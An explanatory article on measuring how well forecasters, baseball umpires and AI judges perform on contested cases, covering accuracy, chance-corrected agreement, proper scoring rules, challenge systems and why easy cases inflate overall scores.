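# Measuring the skill of forecasters, judges and AI overseers on contested cases

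## How evaluators are scored

An evaluator is a person or an AI system whose job is to give a verdict, a rating or a probability for each of many cases. Examples include a radiologist who marks scans as suspicious or clear, a journal referee, a worker who labels online posts, and a forecaster who gives a probability of rain. An AI judge is a language model that rates or compares outputs, often those of other models. An overseer is an evaluator, human or AI, whose verdicts people rely on to check or correct the work of an AI system.

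Most evaluators get a single grade averaged over every case they have handled, and most of those cases are usually easy. The grade may therefore be a poor measure of their skill on contested cases, where competent evaluators disagree or are unsure before anyone knows the answer. Understanding why requires a handful of scores used by meteorologists, doctors, linguists and AI researchers, who sometimes have different names for the same score.

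### What a verdict is compared with

Every score needs a reference answer to compare the verdict with. Sometimes this is a measured fact, such as a biopsy result. For a forecaster, it is a later outcome, such as whether it rained. Where neither exists, researchers pool labels from several people. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), for example, checks its AI judges against pooled labels from five experts. Developers of AI judges often call a collection of cases with trusted labels a "golden set".

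The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists, acknowledges in its guide to forecast verification that observations contain errors and that forecasters mostly ignore these errors. Ignoring them is acceptable when they are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts. That condition is much harder to meet with pooled human labels, because the raters may differ from one another about as much as the evaluator differs from them, and some questions have no single right answer.

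### Accuracy, hits and false alarms

For yes-or-no verdicts, everything starts from a table of four counts. The Joint Working Group offers an invented year of daily rain forecasts:

| | It rained | It stayed dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: rain | 82 | 38 | 120 |
| Forecast: no rain | 23 | 222 | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the reference answer, here (82 + 222) / 365 = 0.83. The hit rate, which doctors call sensitivity and computer scientists call recall, is the share of yes cases that the evaluator called yes, here 82 / 105 = 0.78. The false alarm rate is the share of no cases that the evaluator called yes, here 38 / 260 = 0.15. Meteorologists also use a "false alarm ratio", which is easily confused with the false alarm rate. It is the share of yes verdicts, such as forecasts of rain, that turned out wrong, here 38 / 120 =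 0.32.

Accuracy depends heavily on the base rate, the share of cases in which the answer is yes. Rain fell on 29% of these days, so a person who knew nothing about the weather could have reached an accuracy of 0.71 by saying "no rain" every morning, though their hit rate would have been zero.

The problem grows as the event gets rarer. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two AI judges on 1,000 model responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. The first judge caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses. The second caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. Accuracy is 0.85 for the first judge and 0.90 for the second, and it would be 0.92 for a judge that never flagged anything. Someone choosing between the two judges by accuracy would pick the second, even though it misses 36 violations and the first misses 20.

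Collot and colleagues recommend subtracting the false alarm rate from the hit rate, which gives 0.61 for the first judge and 0.49 for the second. Their balanced accuracy puts the same information on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. These measures suit their purpose of comparing how often different models misbehave, but a team that has to review every flagged response by hand might reasonably prefer the second judge.

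### Agreement beyond chance

Another way to deal with lucky matches is to work out how many there would be by chance and take them off. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, does this with the formula

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Take the rain table again. Suppose the forecaster had still predicted rain on 120 days but had picked the days at random. Forecast and weather would then both be "rain" on (120/365) × (105/365) = 9.5% of days, and both "dry" on (245/365) × (260/365) = 47.8%. Chance agreement is the sum, 57.3%. Observed agreement was 83.3%, so

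κ = (0.833 − 0.573) / (1 − 0.573) = 0.61.

The forecaster covered 61% of the distance from chance to perfection. That is a respectable result, though less impressive than "83% correct" sounds.

Correcting for chance agreement noticeably lowers AI judges' scores. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 AI judges on JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with labels for objective correctness. GPT-4o matched the labels 66.7% of the time, but its kappa was 0.31, about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Claude Opus 4.6, a much newer model, matched them 95.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.875.

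Norman and colleagues report that raw agreement exceeds kappa by an average of 24 points across all 21 judges on JudgeBench, and by 39 points on MT-Bench, an older benchmark. They attribute the MT-Bench gap to chance agreement of about one in three. But with that baseline, 85% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.775, and they report about 0.48. Most of the difference probably comes from comparisons that human raters called a draw, which the raw agreement figure leaves out. The JudgeBench figures are therefore a better guide to the effect of chance correction.

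Kappa is most useful, and also most awkward to interpret, when one label is rare. Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*, describes a task in which people search a text of over 19,000 words and symbols for about 200 that belong to a particular kind of passage. If two annotators each marked 200 with none in common, they would still agree on 98% of the text. Their kappa would be just below zero, correctly showing no agreement beyond chance. But when one label dominates, kappa can also be low for raters who nearly always agree, and a few cases can change it a lot. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside the corrected figures for this reason. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study in which raw agreement was 0.80 but kappa was 0.59 on the same data.

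Kappa in Cohen's form handles two raters. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to missing ratings, and to scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. It is built from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

*Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers label ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six, so observed disagreement is 0.4. Between them they used fourteen 0s and six 1s, and two labels drawn at random from those twenty would differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19) = 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4 / 0.442 = 0.095, which means that agreement on six items out of ten was barely better than chance. Linguists who label text commonly ask for an alpha or kappa above 0.8 before they trust a set of labels, although that threshold is only a convention.

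None of this measures correctness directly, because two raters can share a mistake and one rater can repeat it. Norman and colleagues found that the small model Qwen 3 8B almost always gave the same verdict when asked again (a reliability of 0.992), yet it strongly favoured answers in a particular position, and its JudgeBench kappa was only 0.29. Collot and colleagues argue that chance correction is irrelevant when the truth is known, because hit and false alarm rates describe the errors without it. They have a good case for measured facts, but where the "truth" is a pooled human label, agreement among the humans still matters because it shows how firm the reference answer is.

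Careful studies report both how well an AI judge agrees with human raters and how well the raters agree with one another. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI models, the AI judge agreed with human raters on 86.7% of labels (κ = 0.71), while the humans agreed with one another on 88.9% (κ = 0.76). The AI judges in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* reached kappas of 0.77 to 0.84 against the pooled labels, within the range for pairs of experts. In both cases the AI judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but these figures don't measure whether the people were right.

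### Scoring probabilities

A forecaster who gives a 90% chance of rain conveys more information than one who just says "rain", and the score should reflect that. The usual choice is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.9 on Monday, when it rains, and 0.6 on Tuesday, when it stays dry. The squared differences are (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36, so the Brier score is 0.185. A forecaster who said 0.5 on both days would have scored 0.25.

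Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted to stop forecasters at the US Weather Bureau from "playing the system", that is, choosing forecasts to improve their scores instead of reporting what they believed. A proper scoring rule removes this temptation. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, define a rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score, calculated from their own beliefs, by reporting those beliefs. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

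The Brier score passes this test, and the proof is short. Let q be the probability the forecaster really believes and p the probability he or she reports. The forecaster expects to pay (1 − p)² with probability q and p² with probability 1 − q:

expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster cannot control the second term. The first is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best only by reporting honestly. Shading a report by some amount worsens the expected score by the square of that amount.

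Some plausible alternatives to the Brier score reward forecasters for exaggerating their certainty. Jolliffe and Stephenson give the example of the linear score, which takes the distance between probability and outcome without squaring it. Lower is better on both scores. A forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain and says so expects a linear score of 0.42, but can expect 0.30 by saying 100%. Under the Brier score, the same exaggeration worsens the expected score from 0.21 to 0.30.

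A proper score can still be hard to interpret. Brier's paper lists ten actual rain forecasts with a score of 0.19, or 0.095 on the modern scale (his formula counts both "rain" and "no rain", which doubles the score). It rained on three of the ten occasions. On the modern scale, someone who said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.21, and someone who said 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25, although neither would have distinguished one day from another. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that no proper score that averages over separate forecasts can give every constant forecast the same mark. No fixed number therefore means "no skill", so a Brier score needs a stated baseline.

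Brier scores also depend on the base rate. If an event happens once in a hundred cases, a forecaster who always says 1% can expect a score of about 0.01, which looks excellent. In *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, Bröcker (2008) splits the score into three terms: how predictable the events were, how closely the stated probabilities match the frequencies that follow, and how well the forecasts separate one kind of case from another.

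Another measure, AUC, depends only on the order in which an evaluator ranks cases. AUC is short for the area under the ROC curve, which plots hit rate against false alarm rate. In *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, Hanley and McNeil (1982) showed for medical diagnosis that AUC is the chance that a randomly drawn yes case gets a higher score than a randomly drawn no case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

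### Where an evaluator adds something

All of these scores are averages, so they depend on which cases are included. The Joint Working Group gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is of high quality but has almost no value because people would expect clear skies anyway. The group also warns that pooling unlike cases can hide differences in performance, because the result leans towards the most common kind of case, such as days without severe weather.

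Artstein gives an example of how much a pooled figure can hide. Four annotators rated the coherence of a computer character's replies on a scale from 1 to 5. Their overall alpha was 0.786, close to the customary threshold. Some replies were direct answers, and the rest were evasions that the character produced when it had not understood the question. Alpha was 0.794 on the direct answers but only 0.097 on the evasions, which made up about half of the data. The annotators could tell a good answer from an evasion, as almost anyone could, but they barely agreed on which evasions were better than others. The overall alpha was therefore a very misleading guide to how reliably they could grade evasions.

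An evaluator is most useful on contested cases, where the verdict is not obvious to everyone. On obvious cases, a cheaper evaluator or a fixed rule would do as well. A useful score therefore measures skill on the contested cases. This is harder to measure than average skill across all cases, because contested cases often have the least reliable reference answers.

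## What makes a case contested

Competent evaluators can disagree about a case, or be unsure of it, for several reasons. Only some of those reasons leave room for one evaluator to do better than another, so a test of contested cases measures skill only if it includes cases contested for those reasons.

### Four kinds of doubtful case

A hard case has a right answer that many competent evaluators miss. For example, a tumour may be so faint on a scan that most radiologists pass the scan as clear, until a biopsy finds it. Hard cases are the best place to look for skill, because some evaluators find the right answer more often than others.

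An ambiguous case has more than one defensible verdict. Artstein's annotators graded the computer character's evasive replies inconsistently, and many of those replies were probably ambiguous. If a researcher picks a single grade as the reference answer for such a reply, the score mostly measures whether an evaluator shares the researcher's taste. Scoring ambiguous cases fairly requires a reference that allows for several answers.

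An unpredictable case has a right answer, but nobody can know it when the verdict is due. The standard example is a fair coin toss. A forecaster who gives heads a probability of 0.5 can expect a Brier score of 0.25, and one who says 0.9 can expect 0.41. Coin tosses can therefore reveal overconfidence, but nobody can beat 0.25 except by luck. Outside games of chance, it is often difficult to tell an unpredictable question from a hard one, because predictability depends on what information people have. The practical test is whether anyone consistently does better than chance on such questions.

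In a case near a decision threshold, the thing being judged is close to the point where the verdict changes. Suppose a courier refuses parcels over 20 kg and a customer brings one that weighs 20.1 kg. A clerk with a scale can decide this easily, but one who has to judge by lifting the parcel will find it nearly impossible. A case near the threshold is hard only when the evaluator can't perceive a difference that small. Such cases can reveal skill, since a clerk with a finer feel for weight will get more of them right, but the result also depends on whether the clerk tends to accept or refuse parcels when unsure. A clerk with no feel for weight who refuses every doubtful parcel will be right about one that weighs 20.1 kg and wrong about one that weighs 19.9 kg.

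### Baseball as a test

People who collect contested cases rarely sort them this carefully and usually rely on a working rule instead. They may keep the cases on which raters disagree, the questions to which a crowd or a market gives a probability near 50%, the cases close to a measured boundary, the decisions that someone appealed, or the cases that some reference group often gets wrong. These rules select different cases, and baseball is useful for comparing them because cameras measure the right answer.

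When a batter doesn't swing at a pitch, the umpire rules on whether it passed through the strike zone, an imaginary area above home plate. The umpire calls a strike if it did and a ball if it didn't. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let him walk to first base. *Strike Zone Update Part 1*, an analysis from the baseball statistics site FanGraphs, puts the overall accuracy of Major League Baseball umpires at 92.8% in 2023 and 92.5% in 2024. This was the first decline since pitch tracking began in 2008.

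Some of these pitches were ambiguous before 2026. According to *Automated Balls and Strikes*, by the umpire-grading site UmpScorecards, it was unclear whether the strike zone was flat or solid and, if flat, where above the plate it stood. A curveball could cross the front of the plate inside the zone and drop below the zone by the middle of the plate, so an umpire could defend either call.

In 2026 MLB introduced the Automated Ball-Strike system (ABS), which lets players challenge a call and have the cameras settle it. The system needed an exact strike zone, so MLB defined one that is 17 inches wide and runs from 27% to 53.5% of the batter's height. The cameras measure the pitch over the middle of the plate. This gave the curveball one right answer, but only because MLB chose a definition. UmpScorecards estimates that grading the same calls from earlier seasons on the new zone would lower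 umpires' accuracy by about half a percentage point.

### Disagreement and even odds

The simplest rule for finding contested cases is to show each case to several raters and keep the ones they disagree on. This needs no reference answer, so researchers can use it on essays or chatbot replies. However, it doesn't separate hard cases from ambiguous ones, and it misses cases where nearly all the raters make the same mistake.

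Only one umpire rules on each pitch, so analysts estimate disagreement by pooling calls on similar pitches. Baseball Savant's *ABS Metrics Documentation*, from MLB's own statistics site, describes a pitch from Enmanuel De Jesus to Fernando Tatis Jr. that had a 46% chance of being called a strike, given its location and the handedness of the players, which means umpires would have split almost evenly on it. The umpire called a ball, the catcher challenged, and the cameras showed that the pitch had clipped the zone. The case was hard, but without the cameras it would have looked just like an ambiguous one. Selecting cases by disagreement can also miss hard ones. If umpires called a ball 95% of the time on a type of pitch that touches the zone, this method would discard those pitches as easy, even though most of the calls were wrong.

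Raters may also disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with the case. Chen, Moskowitz and Shue studied asylum judges in the United States, loan officers in India and baseball umpires. In all three groups, a decision one way made the opposite decision more likely on the next case, even though the order of the cases was close to random. The researchers attribute this to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of similar outcomes is due to end, and estimate that it reversed more than 5% of decisions in some samples. Two equally good judges could therefore disagree about an asylum claim because they had heard different claims before it. Researchers who select cases by disagreement should give each rater the cases in a different order, so that order effects don't fall on the same cases for every rater.

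For forecasts, the usual counterpart is a probability near 50%. It may be the average of many people's forecasts or the price on a prediction market, where traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. Before anyone knows the outcome, this rule identifies questions that public information doesn't settle. But it also counts every coin toss as contested, and it misses questions on which the crowd is confident and wrong. It also misses disagreements about rare events. Forecasters might disagree over whether a bank's chance of failing this year is 2% or 20%, but any average of their forecasts would be far below 50%.

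An average can also hide disagreement. The average forecast is 50% if everyone says 50%, but also if half the forecasters say 10% and half say 90%. Somebody in the split crowd is badly wrong, and the outcomes of many such questions will reveal who, whereas outcomes can't separate forecasters who all say 50%.

Even odds can have different causes in baseball too. UmpScorecards' *Accuracy and Expected Stats* explains that, for seasons before 2026, the site allowed for errors in the tracking system by simulating 500 possible true locations for each pitch. If 250 of the 500 fall inside the zone, the odds are even because the ball's location wasn't measured precisely enough, and no umpire can show skill on that pitch. The odds on De Jesus's pitch were nearly even because umpires find such pitches difficult, so an umpire with better eyes could call them more accurately than others do.

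### Pitches near the edge

When the distance between a case and the boundary can be measured, an obvious way to select contested cases is to take the closest ones. FanGraphs does this with the "shadow zone", which covers pitches within one ball's width of the edge on either side. Umpires got 81.8% of these calls right in 2023 and 81.3% in 2024. FanGraphs' *Your Final Pre-Robo-Zone Umpire Accuracy Update* gives 82.2% for 2025, compared with 99.73% for all other pitches. Umpires missed a pitch outside the shadow zone about once every four games.

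The rule therefore catches nearly all of the mistakes. It also protects against changes in the mix of pitches, which is FanGraphs' main reason for using it. A comparison with the minor leagues, where less experienced players compete, shows how much the mix can matter:

| 2025 season | Major-league umpires | Minor-league umpires |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within a ball's width of the edge | 82.2% | 81.6% |
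| Accuracy on all other pitches | 99.73% | 99.71% |
| Share of calls within a ball's width of the edge | 39.5% | 36.4% |
| Overall accuracy | 92.8% | 93.1% |

The minor-league umpires were less accurate on close pitches and very slightly less accurate on the rest, yet they were more accurate overall. Minor-league pitchers have worse control and hit the edges of the zone less often, so the umpires there had more easy calls. A challenge system, already in use in the minor leagues, also helped by correcting some of their mistakes.

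Even so, a ball's width is a generous definition of "close". Umpires get more than four in five of these calls right, so many of them can't be in much doubt. *The Anatomy of a Missed Call*, an analysis by the small independent site Called Third, breaks the 2025 season down more finely, grading the calls against the 2026 strike zone.

| Distance from the edge of the zone | Umpires' accuracy |
|---|---|
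| Less than 0.5 inches | 60.1% |
| 0.5 to 1 inch | 68.6% |
| 1 to 1.5 inches | 78.9% |
| 1.5 to 2 inches | 85.3% |
| 2 to 3 inches | 92.4% |
| More than 3 inches | 98.6% |

An analyst could keep only the most doubtful pitches, those within half an inch of the edge, but a game has only about nine of them. Over thirty games an umpire would face about 270, and chance alone would typically move his accuracy on them by three percentage points in either direction. Tracking errors also matter most for these pitches. ABC7's *MLB 2026* (2026) mentions a dozen challenges to pitches that fell within the system's stated margin of error. The system's ruling on such a pitch is final but may not match where the ball went, and an umpire who agrees with it does so by luck.

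For a long time, the people grading umpires forgave mistakes near the edge of the strike zone. MLB used to count a strike call as correct if the pitch missed the zone by less than two inches. UmpScorecards counted a call as wrong only if it was more than 90% sure of the error, and it estimates that dropping this allowance adds about 1.5 wrong calls per 100. These allowances are fair to umpires when the measurements are poor, but they also remove from the score many of the pitches on which a very good umpire could do better than an average one.

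In 2025 MLB tightened its standard to three-quarters of an inch on either side of the edge, and umpires responded by calling more balls. Overall accuracy reached a record, but accuracy on pitches inside the zone fell by 1.7 percentage points, the largest drop in four straight years of decline. In 2025, 68% of the pitches that batters let go by were outside the zone, so leaning towards "ball" is an easy way to raise overall accuracy. It also works near the edge, where 55% of the pitches are outside. Some of the gain on close pitches may therefore come from umpires calling "ball" more often when unsure, rather than from seeing pitches better.

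Few other fields have a measurable boundary like the edge of the strike zone. A journal referee, for example, can't measure how far a manuscript is from being publishable. And in a field where cases can be hard for many reasons, distance from one boundary wouldn't reflect most of those reasons.

### Challenged calls

Selecting the decisions that somebody appealed is attractive because the people involved identify the contested cases. In baseball, the batter, pitcher or catcher can challenge a call right after the pitch. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails. According to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026), players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 season, or 4.35 a game, and the automated system overturned 5,686 of the calls (54%).

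Players challenge the calls they think are wrong, so umpires have a higher error rate on challenged calls than on close calls in general. A rough calculation shows how much higher. In 2025 umpires ruled on about 150 pitches a game. About 60 of these were within a ball's width of the edge of the strike zone, and umpires got about 10.7 of the 60 wrong. Suppose they did equally well in 2026 and that all the challenges were on close pitches. Players would then have challenged 4.35 of the 60 calls and overturned 2.34. That leaves about 56 unchallenged close calls, of which about 8.4 were wrong. The error rate would be 54% on challenged calls, 15% on unchallenged close calls and 18% on all close calls.

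Replay reviews of other umpiring decisions had already shown the same gap between umpires' accuracy overall and their accuracy on reviewed calls. Close Call Sports' *Overturned 49% by Replay, Umpires Still 99.5% Accurate* (2019) reports that officials had overturned 4,046 of the 8,212 calls sent to video review since 2014, while umpires were right on 99.5% of the calls open to review. Bleacher Report's *New MLB Rumors Reveal Umps 'Quietly Stewing'* (2026) reports that MLB put umpires' ball-strike accuracy at 93.5% early in the 2026 season, up from 92.7% at the same point in 2025. Players were winning 54% of their challenges at the time.

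How sure a player should be before challenging depends on what is at stake. Baseball Savant's formula treats a lost challenge as costing 0.2 runs. Let v be the number of runs that a successful challenge would gain and q the chance of success. A challenge is worth making if the expected gain is larger than the expected cost:

qv > 0.2(1 − q), or q > 0.2 / (0.2 + v).

A player needs to be only 40% sure that a call is wrong to challenge it when 0.3 runs are at stake, but 80% sure when 0.05 runs are at stake. Players who follow this rule will lose many of their challenges at important moments and win most of those they make at unimportant ones, whoever the umpire is.

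The results fit this pattern. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis*, which covers the season up to mid-June, shows that players won 58.9% of their challenges on the first pitch to a batter, when little is at stake. They won 38.3% on a full count, when the next ball or strike ends the batter's turn. Teams that still had both challenges won 60.2% of the time in the first inning and 36.3% in the ninth, which is normally the last. Players probably take more chances late in the game because an unused challenge is worth nothing once it ends. Umpires can't have improved enough in a few hours to explain the drop.

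The rate also depends on who is challenging. Over the full season, catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. Catchers have a much better view of the zone than pitchers do, so an umpire would probably look less accurate if a team left its challenges to the catcher.

Appeals also miss many mistakes, so a list of successful appeals is a poor guide to how many errors there were. J.T. Realmuto of the Philadelphia Phillies won 81% of his challenges, the highest rate among catchers who made at least 75. But Baseball Savant found that he challenged only 27% of the calls he could have overturned, and it ranked him last among catchers for the value of his challenges. Bryce Harper overturned 66% of the calls he could have as a batter, the best figure for any hitter with at least ten challenges. The average catcher gained only 40% of the runs he could have gained by overturning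 mistakes, according to Baseball Savant's season figures.

Sports writers have nevertheless begun to grade umpires by the share of challenged calls that the system overturned. FanSided's *How accurate are the World Series umpires?* (2026) gave this rate for the seven umpires due to work behind the plate in the World Series. Nic Lentz had the lowest, with 72 of 149 calls overturned (48.3%), and the article called him the best of the group. Dan Bellino had the highest, with 85 of 142 (59.9%), and the article questioned his selection. It also said that good overall control of the strike zone matters more.

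The overturn rate doesn't support this ranking. An umpire who makes five mistakes in a game and has three of five challenged calls overturned has the same 60% rate as one who makes fifteen mistakes and has six of ten overturned. Chance alone would typically move a rate of 54% by about four points over about 140 challenges, so Bellino's figure isn't far from the league average. The *MLB ABS Challenge Tracker*, a website listing these rates for every umpire, warns that they also reflect how selectively teams challenged.

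Players could challenge about half of all pitches, and Baseball Savant tries to identify those that were reasonable to challenge, which are about 5%. This smaller group is sensible for judging players' decisions, but it would make umpires look far less accurate than they are, because it includes every wrong call that a player could have challenged and only some of the correct ones. A correct call is included only if it was both close and valuable, or if players often challenge pitches like it.

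### Expected accuracy

The remaining rule is to choose the cases that a reference group often gets wrong. It requires a reference answer and a record of how the group performed, but it catches shared mistakes that selecting by disagreement would miss. If umpires wrongly call a certain type of pitch a ball 95% of the time, they hardly disagree about it, but the pitch still counts as hard under this rule.

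UmpScorecards gives every pitch an "expected accuracy", which is the chance that an average umpire would call it correctly. A fastball down the middle has an expected accuracy close to 100%, while a breaking ball that clips the edge of the strike zone has a much lower one. The average over all the pitches in a game is the accuracy expected of an average umpire on those pitches. UmpScorecards subtracts it from the umpire's actual accuracy to get "Accuracy Above Expected".

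Take two invented umpires who each rule on 150 pitches. The average umpire gets 99% of easy pitches right and 80% of close ones.

| | Umpire A | Umpire B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy pitches | 100 | 120 |
| Close pitches | 50 | 30 |
| Correct calls expected of an average umpire | 139 | 142.8 |
| Correct calls made | 141 | 142 |
| Actual accuracy | 94.0% | 94.7% |
| Expected accuracy | 92.7% | 95.2% |
| Difference in percentage points | +1.3 | −0.5 |

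B has the higher accuracy, but A did better than an average umpire would have, and B did worse. The comparison uses all the pitches, so nobody has to decide how close a pitch must be to count as contested. Easy pitches barely affect the difference, because almost every umpire gets them right.

To estimate the chances, UmpScorecards first trains a gradient boosted classifier, which combines many small decision trees, on the whole previous season. It then adjusts the model's probabilities to fit umpires' calls from the last 30 days, because umpires tend to improve over time and the way they call the zone can shift. It scores umpires' original calls, before any challenge, so the players' choices don't affect the result.

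An umpire's score still depends on how well other umpires call pitches. If every umpire improves by the same amount, expected accuracy rises equally and the difference between actual and expected accuracy stays at zero, so the score doesn't measure whether umpiring as a whole is getting better. A pitch that is hard for umpires may also be much easier for someone with a different view, such as the catcher.

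The model also has to include whatever makes a pitch difficult to call. Called Third found that umpires called strikes on 51.7% of pitches within 1.5 inches of the edge when the catcher was the best at "framing", or receiving the ball so that it looks like a strike, and on 33.0% when he was the worst. If a model includes a pitch's location but not the catcher, it will underestimate how hard the pitches are for an umpire who happens to work with skilled framers, and his score will be too low.

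## How easy cases inflate overall accuracy

Minor-league umpires scored higher than major-league umpires on overall accuracy largely because they had more easy calls. Easy cases can also distort comparisons between evaluators who handled the same cases.

### A weighted average

Let c be the share of cases that are contested. Then

overall accuracy = (1 − c) × accuracy on easy cases + c × accuracy on contested cases.

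Suppose two evaluators give yes-or-no verdicts on the same 1,000 cases, of which 100 are contested.

| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy cases right, out of 900 | 891 (99%) | 864 (96%) |
| Contested cases right, out of 100 | 50 (50%) | 75 (75%) |
| Overall accuracy | 94.1% | 93.9% |
| Overall accuracy if half the cases were contested | 74.5% | 85.5% |

A ranks first despite doing no better than a coin toss on the contested cases. If half the cases were contested, B would lead by 11 points. A's 3-point lead on easy cases exactly offsets B's 25-point lead on contested ones when the contested share, c, is 3/28, or about 10.7%. Above that share, B ranks first. With 108 contested cases instead of 100, B would be ahead.

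Averaging over all cases hides a large difference between A and B on contested ones. The overall gap between them is only two cases in 1,000, which could easily be luck. On contested cases, the gap is 25 in 100, which luck would very rarely produce.

Someone who sees only A's overall score can't work out A's accuracy on contested cases either. Even if they know that one case in ten is contested, an overall accuracy of 94.1% could mean anything from 41% to 100% on those cases. Often they won't know the share of contested cases, which varies widely. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) sorted the items in three software-engineering benchmarks by how closely human raters agreed. The group with the least agreement contained from 3% to 50% of the items, depending on the benchmark and the quality being rated.

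### When one answer is rare

As with the rain forecasts, accuracy is also inflated when one answer is much more common than the other. The classic example is from 1884, when J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of three months of tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the counts:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
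|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast: no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 96.6% of the time. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who said "no tornado" every time would have been right 98.2% of the time. Gilbert objected that Finley had scored "tornado" and "no tornado" forecasts as if they were equally difficult. Tornadoes were so rare that most of the 2,680 correct "no tornado" forecasts were probably easy.

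The philosopher C. S. Peirce suggested a different score the same year, the hit rate minus the false alarm rate. Finley scores 28/51 − 72/2,752 = 0.52, and a forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores zero. Peirce imagined someone who is infallible on some occasions and guesses at random on the rest. To match Finley's score, this person would have to be infallible 52% of the time.

Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy, which is based on Peirce's score. It is the average of an evaluator's accuracy on yes cases and on no cases, so it equals the overall accuracy the evaluator would have if the two kinds of case were equally common. Finley's balanced accuracy is 0.76.

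Collot and colleagues' argument for it concerns comparisons between models. Suppose a share x of a model's responses break a rule, and a judge has hit rate h and false alarm rate f. The judge will flag a share

hx + f(1 − x)

of the responses. If two models differ in x by some amount, the shares flagged will differ by only (h − f) times that amount. A judge for which h − f is 0.5 will therefore make a ten-point difference between models look like five points, and random noise can then hide it more easily.

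They also simulated 100,000 choices among three invented judges. Choosing by balanced accuracy picked the judge that was best at ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for ordinary accuracy. But they drew both error rates at random from between 0 and 1, so about half of the judges were worse than guessing, and the advantage may be different for real judges. Tests that ask a judge to pick the better of two answers avoid the imbalance by design, and some of them consist entirely of difficult pairs.

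Balanced accuracy corrects for how common each answer is, but easy cases can still inflate it. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research centre, notes that Peirce's score tends towards the hit rate when events are rare, because correct "no" forecasts far outnumber false alarms. If we removed 2,000 occasions on which nobody would have expected a tornado and Finley correctly forecast none, his false alarm rate would rise from 2.6% to 9.6% and his score would fall from 0.52 to 0.45, although his skill hadn't changed. Pooling easy and difficult cases can inflate forecasters' skill scores in a similar way.

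AI judges also find some wrong answers much easier to reject than others. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) had language models grade answers to trivia questions. GPT-4 rejected 98.3% of the answers that named a wrong person or thing, but only 33.9% of those that were incomplete. Their example of an incomplete answer is a list of the Tudor monarchs that gives "Edward" and "Mary" instead of "Edward VI" and "Mary I". Some people might accept that answer, so some of these cases are probably ambiguous. GPT-4 would catch 92% of wrong answers if nine in ten named a wrong person or thing and the rest were incomplete, but only 66% if the two types were equally common.

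### AI judges that accept almost everything

Most of the work that AI judges check is acceptable, so a judge can have high accuracy even if it rarely notices a mistake. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, tested this with 366 incorrect Python programs by high-school students. They asked 14 language models to write feedback to help the students fix their mistakes, then asked the same models to judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models and found that about 7.6% of it was invalid, because it made a wrong suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

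Most of the judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid feedback. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid. Here is how judges with these rates would score if 90% of outputs were valid:

| | Valid outputs accepted | Invalid outputs caught | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
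| Accepting everything | 100% | 0% | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| Typical judge | 96% | 25% | 88.9% | 60.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.8% | 53.5% | 80.8% | 68.7% |

Ranking by balanced accuracy exactly reverses the ranking by accuracy.

The invalid feedback was also harder to judge. The 14 judges were unanimously right on 58% of the valid items but only 2% of the invalid ones, and they were unanimously wrong on more than a quarter of the invalid ones. A typical judge would therefore be poor at comparing models. By Collot and colleagues' formula, a ten-point difference between two models in the share of valid feedback would appear as about two points in the judge's ratings.

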